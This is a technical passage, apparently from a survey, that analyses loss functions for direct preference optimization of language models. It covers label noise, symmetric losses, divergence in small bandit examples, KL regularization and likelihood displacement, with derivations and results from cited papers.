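The choice model also allows abstention. Bradley-Terry assumes that an annotator always picks one response, so $F(z)+F(-z)=1$. Zhou and colleagues require only that the sum be at most 1, and the remainder is the probability that the annotator declines to choose. Their main axiom is about strengths of preference. If A beats B by more than D beats E, and B beats C by more than E beats F, then A must beat C by more than D beats F. Earlier versions of this theory assumed a continuum of options. Zhou and colleagues instead use simple lotteries, in which the annotator compares a response with a random draw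 from two others.

The required margins of the previous sections can also be interpreted as allowing annotators to abstain. The loss $-\log\sigma(x-\gamma)$ implies that they choose A with probability $\sigma(x-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=1$ and two equally good responses, they would choose each one 27% of the time and abstain 46% of the time. Most preference datasets don't record abstentions, so they can't be used to check that rate.

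The main theorem is that any strictly decreasing $f$ fits any strictly increasing choice curve $F$. The proof is constructive and has three steps when the functions are differentiable and there is no abstention.

1. Let $q=F(x)$ be the predicted probability that annotators choose A. If an annotator picks B, the loss is $f(-x)$, which increases with $x$ and so with $q$. Call it $\ell_0(q)$.
2. Define a companion loss $\ell_1$ for the case where the annotator picks A, with the slope $\ell_1'(q)=-\frac{1-q}{q}\,\ell_0'(q)$.
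3. The slope of the expected loss $p\,\ell_1(q)+(1-p)\,\ell_0(q)$ is then $\ell_0'(q)\,(q-p)/q$. It is negative below $q=p$ and positive above, so the two losses together are strictly proper.

The theorem holds without convexity because the argument doesn't use the curvature of $f$. However, $f$ must keep decreasing, which excludes IPO, whose loss turns upward, and the flat part of the hinge loss.

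The theorem does not guarantee that training recovers the choice probabilities, because training doesn't use the companion loss. It applies the same $f$ whichever response is chosen. For the *sigmoid loss*, $f(x)=1-\sigma(x)$, with Bradley-Terry choices, the construction gives $\ell_0(q)=q$ and $\ell_1(q)=q-\log q$, and the expected loss is lowest at $q=p$. Actual training minimizes the absolute error, $p(1-q)+(1-p)q$, which is lowest at $q=1$ whenever a majority prefers A. The trained policy recovers the choice probabilities only if $\ell_1(q)=\ell_0(1-q)$, as for the logistic and Savage losses. Developers can therefore forget the choice model, as Zhou and colleagues advise, when asking whether a suitable proper loss exists, but not when asking what their own loss recovers from data.

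They also show that the KL divergence in DPO is harder to replace. With more than two responses, log loss is the only proper loss whose value depends solely on the probability assigned to the response that occurred. Replacing the KL divergence with another regularizer of that simple form breaks properness.

Zhou and colleagues compared the exponential loss with a non-convex variant that equals $e^{-x}$ for $x \ge \log(2/a)$ and levels off at $a$ as $x$ decreases further. They trained Gemma 2 2B for 200 steps on batches of eight pairs from UltraFeedback, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers to AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Averaged over two runs, the variant beat the exponential loss in 53.0% of comparisons for $a=3$, 54.5% for $a=6$ and 44.6% for $a=10$. The last result is odd because the two losses differ least for $a=10$, where they are identical above a scaled margin of −1.6. A win rate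 five points below 50% with a nearly identical loss suggests that variation between runs is as large as the reported gains. Zhou and colleagues call this a toy experiment and draw no firm conclusion from it.

### Flipped labels

A better reason to give up convexity is that some labels are wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real datasets are noisy. The standard model flips each label independently with the same probability $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, which turns a true preference of $p$ into an observed one of

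$$\tilde p=(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon.$$

Flips don't change which response has the majority. van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, point out that any calibrated loss therefore still gets every sign right if the model is unrestricted. But flips shrink the margins. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, DPO's margin falls from 4.1 to 2.4 for a 60% majority, from 22 to 10 for a 90% majority, and from 46 to 13 for a 99% majority. Restricted models may also get signs wrong. van Rooyen and colleagues quote a result by Long and Servedio for linear classifiers. On some datasets, with any nonzero flip rate, minimizing any loss in a large convex class, including the logistic loss, gives a classifier no better than random guessing.

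A *symmetric* loss avoids this. Suppose $f(x)+f(-x)=K$ for every $x$. A flipped label replaces $f(x)$ with $f(-x)$, so the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)f(x)+\varepsilon f(-x)=(1-2\varepsilon)f(x)+\varepsilon K.$$

Label flips multiply the expected loss by a positive constant and add another constant. This doesn't change how policies rank by expected loss, so the best policy in any class, however restricted, stays the same.

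Only a straight line is both convex and symmetric in this way. If $f$ is convex, so is $f(-x)$. By symmetry, $f(-x)$ equals $K-f(x)$, which is concave. A function that is both convex and concave is linear. This gives the *unhinged loss*, $1-x$, which is the hinge loss without its floor at zero. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, note that it must be unbounded below. For a language model, it is the unweighted objective that Rafailov and colleagues warn against.

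Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that strong regularization makes ordinary convex losses behave like the unhinged loss. The local theory leads to the same conclusion, because every smooth loss is nearly linear when the scaled margins are small. DPO with a small $\beta$ and short training should therefore tolerate uniform label flips better than DPO whose margins have spread out.

IPO can correct for flipped labels by lowering $\beta$. On a pair with true preference $p$, flips shrink the target from $2p-1$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)(2p-1)$. If the developer also multiplies $\beta$ by $1-2\varepsilon$, the expected loss becomes a constant multiple of the clean one, plus another constant, so the best policy in any class is the same as without flips. For $\varepsilon=0.2$, $\beta$ would drop from 0.1 to 0.06. This is consistent with the theorem about straight lines, even though the squared loss is convex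 and not symmetric, because the theorem applies only when $\beta$ stays fixed. DPO has no equivalent correction, because flips compress its margins unevenly.

Symmetric losses discard information about the size of a majority. The expected loss on a pair is $(2p-1)f(x)$ plus a constant, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority have the same minimizer, which for the sigmoid loss is an infinite margin. No symmetric loss can be strictly proper, and *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) suggests that strictly proper losses are not robust to any label noise. Minimizing a strictly proper loss estimates the probability of the observed labels, including the flipped ones.

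For the earlier cycle of 73% majorities (A over B, B over C, C over A), equal scores are optimal under every convex loss. Under the sigmoid loss, which is not convex, equal scores give an average loss of 0.50, but ranking A far above B and B far above C gives 0.42. The orders B, C, A and C, A, B give the same loss with the same wide gaps, so an arbitrary detail of training decides which response ranks first.

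### Experiments with symmetric losses

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace DPO's logistic loss with symmetric losses. They prove that the optimal policy earns a higher true reward than the reference policy if the fitted reward orders all responses correctly. The gain in average true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is positive because the two rise together. The theorem covers every calibrated loss, so it doesn't by itself favor symmetric ones.

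They also argue that the flip rate may depend on the label, because swapping the two responses turns one kind of error into the other. This works for an annotator who favors whichever answer comes first, if the order of responses is random. It doesn't work for their example of an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers regardless of quality. That annotator errs only on pairs where GPT-4's answer is worse. A symmetric loss weights each pair by one minus twice its flip rate, so the policy would learn less from those pairs.

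In a synthetic test, the researchers trained an image network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with larger digits more likely to be preferred. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on 20,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets, and used GPT-4o mini to compare the Llama model's answers with reference responses. The *ramp loss* in the table is $(1-x)/2$, clipped to between 0 and 1. rDPO corrects the logistic loss for a known rate of flipped labels, and the researchers gave it the true rate.

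| Loss | Digits: accuracy, 0% flips | 40% flips | HH: win rate, 0% flips | 40% flips | UltraFeedback: win rate, 0% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 89.8 | 58.3 | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| rDPO | – | – | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| Unhinged | 77.7 | 61.6 | – | – | – | – |
| Ramp | 92.2 | 70.8 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 91.2 | 68.8 | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

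The results on digits fit the theory well. Performance with the unhinged loss declines slowly as more labels are flipped, but it starts 12 points below the logistic loss. The bounded symmetric losses do well at every flip rate. The effect is smaller on language models. The sigmoid loss beats DPO by 5.2 points on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, but it already leads by 3.0 points without added flips. All methods used $\beta=0.1$, so part of the lead may reflect a difference in regularization strength. The ten seeds in this test varied the sampled answers, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

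### Modeling the flips

Instead of making the loss insensitive to flips, a developer can include them in the probability model. If the true preference follows Bradley-Terry and each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the likelihood of an observed choice gives the loss

$$f(x)=-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(x)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-x)\big].$$

Wang and colleagues derive this loss, up to a constant, by correcting the optimal noisy policy, and call the method unbiased DPO (UDPO). Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, relate two older methods to the same likelihood. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which smooths the labels, minimizes an upper bound on the loss, and rDPO applies an unbiased correction to the logistic loss. Both simplify to the logistic loss plus a straight line:

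$$\text{cDPO: }\log(1+e^{-x})+\varepsilon x,\qquad \text{rDPO: }\log(1+e^{-x})-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,x.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a single label per pair, cDPO stops raising the scaled margin at 1.4, while rDPO keeps raising it without limit.

The true flip rate is usually unknown, so Wang and colleagues tune their estimate of it. They prove that overestimating the rate does no harm, but their proof assumes that the true preference on every pair is certain. When annotators disagree, UDPO treats minority preferences as errors. If 70% of annotators prefer A, no labels are flipped and the developer sets $\varepsilon=0.2$, the loss is lowest at a predicted preference of 83% for A. With the same $\varepsilon$, the best margin is infinite for any majority of 80% or more.

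Wang and colleagues searched for the best hyperparameters for each baseline. GPT-5 compared the answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model, and the table gives the win rates for Llama 3.2 3B. Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO designed for worst-case noise.

| Method | HH, 0% flips | 20% | 40% | TL;DR, 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
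| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.3 | 69.3 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.5 | 77.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| UDPO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 85.3 | 77.2 |

UDPO had the highest average, 85.9% compared with 85.3% for Dr. DPO and 71.4% for DPO. Its lead over Dr. DPO is too small to mean much. IPO's win rate on HH rose by almost four points when a fifth of the labels were flipped, which must be noise or an effect of tuning. On the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, UDPO led Dr. DPO by an average of 2.8 points. On UltraFeedback, UDPO won 74.3% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 72.7% for IPO and 65.4% for DPO.

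The gap between DPO and the rest is much larger, and IPO closes most of it without modeling the noise. The two groups got very different results for rDPO. With 40% of the labels flipped on HH, it beat DPO by 15 points in Wang and colleagues' experiment and by 0.1 in Nishimori and colleagues', although both fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Their judges, opponents and tuning differed, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the setup.

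### Errors and hard cases

Apart from the unhinged loss and the convex corrections, these losses resist noise by giving little or no weight to pairs that the model ranks badly. The table shows $-f'(x)$, the strength of the push toward a larger margin.

| Scaled margin $x$ | Logistic | Savage | Sigmoid | UDPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.086 | 0.045 | 0.12 |
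| −1 | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.035 |

Since margins start at zero, a pair's margin reaches −3 only if training on other pairs lowers it that far. The pair's label then contradicts what the model has learned from the rest of the data. The label may be wrong, or the pair may be an exception that the model has yet to learn, and the loss is the same in both cases.

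Luo and colleagues prove that a single label is often not enough to tell whether it was flipped. If the true scaled margin $d$ is known and a flip has probability 1/2, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for $d=1$ and 5% for $d=3$. Identifying every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires true margins of about $\log n$. For 60,000 pairs this is 11, so annotators would have to be 99.998% certain on every pair.

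Their own method gives each pair a reliability weight between 0 and 1, which is adjusted along with the policy during training. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, one half removes its effect, and 0 reverses it. The win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it was higher than that of DPO trained on the original labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from features of the text, and predicts preferences more accurately than DPO on data where the noise varies in this way.

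Studies of difficult pairs differ on whether to drop them. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), dropping the pairs with the highest validation loss improved DPO on all four models and both datasets tested. The gain was larger on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain mislabeled pairs, than on a cleaner dataset, so some of the difficult pairs were probably errors. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also found that DPO did worse on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on 5,000 pairs with similar quality scores than on 5,000 pairs with very different scores. But it cites evidence that dropping difficult pairs can hurt truthfulness, and argues for keeping them and training on them differently.

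## Small constructed examples: preferences that always go one way

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO in response to how DPO behaves when every label on a pair agrees. They argue from examples with two to four possible responses, few enough that we can work out the policy each loss produces.

### The objection to DPO

If annotators always prefer response A to response B, the logistic loss has no minimum at any positive $\beta$, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Training therefore pushes the policy's probability of B toward zero, even if the developer chose a very large $\beta$ to keep the model near the reference.

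With a uniform reference policy over the two responses, IPO's optimum instead gives A a probability of $\sigma(1/\beta)$. This is 99% at $\beta=0.2$, 62% at $\beta=2$ and 51% at $\beta=20$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference, as the developer expects.

The problem begins before preferences reach 100%. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Azar and colleagues give an example with four responses. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the other two 75% of the time, while the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that DPO favors the first response and IPO the fourth, and they attribute the difference to the 99% preference. But if the data compare all pairs equally often, the 99% preference can't explain it. At DPO's optimum, each response's predicted number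 of wins equals its actual number, so responses with higher overall win rates get higher scores. The fourth response wins 75% of its comparisons and the first about 50%, so DPO's optimum also favors the fourth. The reported difference must come from how the pairs were sampled or how the model was trained.

### Three responses, three comparisons

The best-known example is a bandit, a decision problem with a fixed set of options and a single choice. It has three responses and three recorded comparisons: $y_1$ over $y_2$, $y_2$ over $y_3$, and $y_1$ over $y_3$. The trained policy has one adjustable score per response, starting at zero, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Because the reference policy is uniform, a pair's margin is the difference between its two scores.

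Azar and colleagues trained this policy for 18,000 steps using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. With DPO, the policy's probability of choosing $y_1$ approached 1 at every regularization strength they tried. With IPO, the policy stayed near the reference policy when regularization was strong. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment at $\beta=1$ with all six losses they list.

The upward and downward pushes on the score of $y_2$ cancel, so the scores always have the form $(a,0,-a)$. The margins are $a$ for the two neighboring pairs and $2a$ for the outer pair, so the total loss is $2f(a)+f(2a)$.

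- For the squared loss, the slope is $4(a-1)+4(2a-1)$, which is zero at $a=\tfrac23$. The probabilities are 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. No pair has the target margin of 1, because the neighboring pairs stop short of it and the outer pair overshoots.
- For the hinge loss, all three pairs push until $a=\tfrac12$, when the outer margin reaches 1. The neighboring pairs keep pushing until $a=1$. Training stops there, at scores of $(1,0,-1)$ and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adam's momentum may carry the scores slightly further.
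- For the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the slope is negative at every $a$, so $a$ grows without limit and $y_1$ approaches certainty.

The last column of the table gives the probability of $y_1$ after training with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, with the same learning rate and number of steps.

| Loss | Slope at large positive margins | Final $a$ | Final probability of $y_1$ | After 18,000 steps |
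|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | Negative, fading toward zero | No limit | 1 | 0.98 |
| Exponential | Negative, fading toward zero | No limit | 1 | 0.98 |
| Savage | Negative, fading toward zero | No limit | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | Zero | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Truncated squared | Zero | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Squared (IPO) | Positive | 2/3 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Tang and colleagues divide the losses into those whose slope stays negative and those whose slope reaches zero or turns positive as the margin grows. Losses in the second group differ in how they treat margins past the target. Scores of $(10,0,-10)$ also give a hinge loss of zero, although they make $y_1$ 99.995% likely. The hinge and truncated squared losses end with $y_1$ at a probability of 0.67 only because training starts at the reference policy and stops at the first point where the loss is zero. If something else raises a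 margin past its target, these two losses do not bring it back down. This already happens to the outer pair, whose margin reaches 2 as training widens the margins of the neighboring pairs. The squared loss penalizes the excess and keeps the outer margin at 1.33. It is the only one of the six losses with a single optimal policy in this example.

All six losses also move the scores along the same line, so a developer can get IPO's result by stopping DPO early. With plain gradient descent, DPO passes IPO's optimum after about 270 steps and the hinge loss's stopping point after about 490.

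### Maximum-margin classifiers

Work on classification has long contrasted the hinge and logistic losses. A dataset is separable if some linear classifier labels every example correctly. On such data, a support vector machine finds the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. In the bandit, the scores serve as the weights, and the solution is $(1,0,-1)$, which is where training with the hinge loss stops.

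Logistic regression on separable data has no finite solution, but the direction of its weights converges under gradient descent. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the weights grow like $\log t$ times the support vector machine's solution, where $t$ is the number of steps. DPO in the bandit therefore moves toward the point where training with the hinge loss stops, and continues past it. Their proof covers losses with an exponential tail, and Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended it to other tails that fall faster than any power of the margin. With heavier-tailed losses, the weights may converge to a different direction.

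This growth doesn't change a classifier's decisions, and Soudry and colleagues use the result to explain why accuracy on new data can keep improving after the training error reaches zero. But the growth does change a policy's probabilities. Scores of $(1,0,-1)$ give $y_1$ a probability of 67%, and scores of $(5,0,-5)$ give it 99.3%.

### How often data look one-sided

Tang and colleagues remark that people's preferences are almost never deterministic, so losses with a fading slope should behave reasonably well in practice. But the labels for a pair can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer response A, three annotators will all agree 52% of the time. With only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, and under the same 80% split, a fifth of the labels favor the response most annotators like less.

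Contrary labels restore a finite optimum only if they reverse the right comparisons. Adding one record of $y_3$ over $y_1$ to the bandit closes a loop of preferences through all three responses, and DPO's optimum at $\beta=1$ then gives $y_1$ a probability of only 48%. Adding a record of $y_2$ over $y_1$ instead makes the margin between those two responses finite, but $y_3$ still loses every comparison and its probability still goes to zero.

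Azar and colleagues think responses that never win are more common in real data than responses that always win. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will appear rarely or only once, so the data may never show them winning. The dataset they print for this case contains only two opposing comparisons of A and B, so neither loss depends on C's score. Their point holds if we add a comparison that C loses to B. DPO then ends at probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, and IPO at $\beta=1$ ends at 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16.

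The same difficulty appears in bounds on how many preference pairs DPO needs. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, quote a guarantee in which the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows like $R^2e^{4R}$, where rewards range from 0 to $R$. If the strongest preference rises from 73% to 99%, the guarantee requires almost 40 million times as many pairs. This is an upper bound, so DPO may need far fewer, but if a preference always goes one way, $R$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

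### What stops the divergence

In a language model, the pairs share weights. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the case of small updates, in which each margin is roughly a linear function of the change in the weights. DPO then becomes logistic regression with one feature vector per pair, and the loss lacks a finite minimizer only if some change in the weights raises at least one margin and lowers none. In a small model, two similar pairs with opposite labels may rule this out. A large model has more freedom to adjust the margins separately. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider the divergent case realistic because a policy can have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs in the dataset, and most pairs are labeled only once or a few times.

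Shared weights and noisy labels may thus slow the divergence without removing it. Ending training limits it more reliably. Fisch and colleagues say that $\beta$ can limit how fast the policy approaches the degenerate solution but can't change what it converges to. After 18,000 steps of plain gradient descent in the bandit, DPO gives $y_1$ a probability of 99% at $\beta=0.1$, 98% at $\beta=1$ and 63% at $\beta=10$. Reaching 99% at $\beta=10$ would take about $3\times10^{20}$ steps. In any realistic run, a large $\beta$ therefore keeps this policy near the reference, even though the optimum doesn't depend on the reference.

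Adam weakens this slowdown because it enlarges small gradients. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that Adam's steps depend mainly on the signs of the gradients until the gradients become small relative to the constant in its denominator. With the usual constant of $10^{-8}$ and $\beta=1$, the gradient in the bandit becomes that small only at $a\approx17$, where $y_1$ is almost certain. With $\beta=10$, this happens at $a\approx2$, where $y_1$ has a probability of 86%. Azar and colleagues used Adam, which helps explain why DPO came so close to its limit in their runs.

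They mention early stopping as a remedy, but it applies one stopping time to every pair. By then, the model may have drifted too far on some pairs while barely learning others.

### From three responses to text

The bandit can't show whether divergence makes a model's answers worse. $y_1$ won all its comparisons, so a policy that always chooses it does as well as possible on this data. Always choosing $y_1$ is harmful only if the labels overstate the preference, or if the reference policy has qualities that the comparisons don't record. The bandit also has no responses outside the data, and raising one response's score doesn't change the scores of similar responses.

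Fisch and colleagues study such side effects in a model that draws each token independently of its position and context. In one example, the tokens a, b and c start out equally likely, "a b" is the preferred response and "a c" is the rejected one. Raising the margin makes b more likely and c less likely. The probability of "a b" rises from 11% to a peak of 16% at a margin of 1.7, then falls because b takes too much probability from a. At a margin of 6, "a b" is down to 4%, while "b b", which no annotator has seen, has reached 90%.

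A finite target doesn't prevent this. IPO at $\beta=0.1$ has a target margin of 10, at which the probability of "a b" is below 1%. Keeping the margin small protects the preferred response. A developer can do this with a larger $\beta$ in IPO or by stopping DPO earlier. Fisch and colleagues find that the decline is faster when the two responses are similar, so no single stopping time suits every pair. Real language models do take order and context into account, so these numbers don't measure how large the effect is in practice.

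Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate reward model and fit the policy's scaled margins to that model's reward differences by least squares. Those differences are finite, so the margins are too, even with one label per pair. They tested this on summarization with PaLM 2 XS, a Google language model, varying how often the longer summary was preferred in the training data. With unbiased data, the new methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO, so DPO's infinite optimum did no visible damage there. With biased data, the new methods did better than both. IPO also has finite target margins, so keeping the margins finite cannot fully explain that advantage.

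## Regularization on the dataset compared with KL divergence

Near the reference policy, a margin loss restrains the trained policy through the dataset penalty, which depends only on the training pairs. The KL divergence in the RLHF objective depends on what the trained policy generates, so limiting one doesn't always limit the other. A model can therefore have a finite margin on every training pair and still be far from the reference policy on other text.

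### When the gradients agree

Tang and colleagues connect the two quantities through their gradients. Let $u(y)=\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ be the log-ratio of response $y$, and let $g(y)=\nabla\log\pi(y)$. The average of $g$ over responses sampled from the policy is zero because the policy's probabilities sum to 1.

1. The KL divergence is $\sum_y\pi(y)\,u(y)$. Its gradient is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[u\,g]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]$, and the second term is zero.
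2. Draw two responses independently from a fixed distribution $\nu$. Their penalty is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_\nu[(u_1-u_2)^2]$, with gradient $\mathbb{E}_\nu[(u_1-u_2)(g_1-g_2)]$.
3. Now set $\nu=\pi$. The cross terms, such as $\mathbb{E}[u_1g_2]$, factor into $\mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[g]=0$. The other two terms are equal, so the gradient of the penalty is $2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[u\,g]=2\nabla\mathrm{KL}$.

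Tang and colleagues omit the factor of two from the identity because of a stray ½ in their derivation. Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) had already proved in *VarGrad* that the gradient of *half* the variance of the log-ratio equals the KL gradient. For independent draws, the penalty is the full variance, so its gradient is twice the KL gradient. The factor changes only the strength of the penalty.

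Richter and colleagues stress that the sampling distribution must stay fixed during differentiation. For example, if two responses each have a reference probability of one half and the policy has margin $s$, the first response has probability $p=\sigma(s)$ under the policy, and the variance is $p(1-p)s^2$. If the sampling distribution instead changes with the policy during differentiation, the variance rises until $s\approx2.4$ and then falls, because the policy rarely produces the second response. Minimizing it from a margin above that point would push the policy further from the reference.

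A similar mistake is possible with one response at a time. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that differentiating $\tfrac12u^2$ on the policy's own samples gives the correct KL gradient on average, while differentiating $u$ gives zero on average. In their small simulations, the KL divergence drifted upward when they differentiated $u$.

An offline method draws its pairs from the dataset's distribution $\mu$. If the reference policy generated the dataset, $\mu$ and the policy are the same at first, and the identity holds approximately while they remain close. Once they diverge, the penalty gives responses the wrong weights. In the two-response example with equal numbers of each response in the data, the penalty at $s=4$ pulls the margin back 14 times as hard as it would with samples from the policy. The penalty doesn't act directly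 on responses that are missing from the dataset.

### Minima far from the reference policy

Tang and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which each response is a number on a line. The reference policy is a mixture of three Gaussians centered at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The trained policy is the same mixture shifted by an adjustable amount $c$. The dataset's distribution has three narrower peaks at randomly chosen positions. Both the KL divergence and the dataset penalty are zero at $c=0$, but the penalty has other local minima, some far from $c=0$.

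The cause is easier to see with the same reference policy and a simpler dataset of two equally large clusters around 0 and 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Shift $c$ | Dataset penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 9.6 |

At a shift of 0.8, the policy's left peak lands on the reference's middle peak, and its middle peak lands on the reference's right peak. The policy's density at both clusters is close to the reference density, so the margins are small. But the policy's right peak has moved to 1.6, where the policy puts 30% of its responses and the reference puts almost none. Gradient descent on the penalty could settle near this shift.

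The example shows that minimizing the penalty need not reduce the KL divergence. It doesn't show that this happens in language model training, where the model starts at the reference policy and can change in many more ways than a single shift.

### Traces from a summarization task

Tang and colleagues trained models with 700 million parameters on a public dataset of human comparisons between summaries. They recorded the dataset penalty and an estimate of the KL divergence over 20,000 steps, at several values of $\beta$. With the squared loss and a large $\beta$, the penalty stayed low and the KL divergence followed it closely. With a small $\beta$, the penalty grew quickly and predicted the KL divergence much less well.

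Within the range where the two were well correlated, the KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 32 and the penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. Both therefore grew about a hundredfold, although Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic. The KL divergence was about ten times the penalty. If the pairs were independent draws from the policy and the policy had changed only slightly, the KL divergence would be about half the penalty. The policy therefore seems to have changed more on its own summaries than the margins in the dataset indicate, so a developer has to generate text to measure the KL divergence.

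The other losses gave similar traces, though KL varied slightly more with the logistic loss than with the rest. This is weak evidence against DPO, because the comparison pools runs at different values of $\beta$ and relies on judging the plots by eye. The curvature ratio can't explain the difference, since the Savage loss has the same ratio as the logistic loss.

### Text outside the dataset

A margin loss doesn't determine the probability of responses outside the data, as Azar and colleagues' three-response example showed, so it can't bound the KL divergence. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses a probability of 50% each and a third response none, and annotators are evenly split between the first two. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% has a margin of zero on the only pair in the data. That minimizes the expected value of all six losses,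 yet the KL divergence is infinite. A language model never gives a response exactly zero probability, but if the reference log-probability of the third response is −100, this 1% still raises the KL divergence to 0.94.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used a three-response construction of this kind in *The Importance of Online Data* to prove that DPO and IPO can have unbounded KL divergence from the reference policy, even when the implicit reward is nearly correct on responses that the reference policy produces. To rule this out, they assume *global coverage*, meaning that no policy under consideration makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference does. DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is then at most proportional to $C$ times the square root of its mean squared reward error.

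RLHF needs only a weaker condition. If the fitted rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most $2R$. The optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference after the KL penalty, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$. The reference therefore has to cover only policies within that bound. DPO has no corresponding limit because nothing bounds its implicit reward on responses outside the data.

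Neither guarantee is very informative for long texts. DPO's bound, like Higuchi and Suzuki's, is too loose to be useful because $C$ is enormous if a policy can concentrate on a single long response. A bounded KL divergence also allows large changes in the probabilities of individual responses. With a divergence of 20, a policy could give one response a probability of 50% even if the reference gave it a probability of about $e^{-40}$.

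### When both responses lose probability

No function of the margin can prevent both responses from becoming less likely together, as the example in the background section showed. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when a gradient step causes such a decline. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step that raises the margin changes them in proportion to

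$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\propto\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle,\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\propto\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2.$$

The preferred response becomes less likely whenever $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and their inner product is 1.2, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 0.2 units and the rejected response's falls by 2.8, so the margin still grows by 2.6. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response's gradient was longer, which makes it more likely that both probabilities fall. If the preferred response's gradient is longer, both responses can become more likely, which is a problem when the aim is to suppress the rejected one.

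The loss function sets only the size and sign of the step, so while DPO, IPO and SLiC are still raising the margin, they all lower the probability of the preferred response under the same condition. They differ in how far they raise the margin.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues' *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) named the fall in preferred responses' probability *likelihood displacement* and examined which responses gain probability instead. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Earlier researchers had blamed limited model capacity or interactions between training examples, so Razin and colleagues trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among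 the answers that gained most. Tests with IPO gave similar results.

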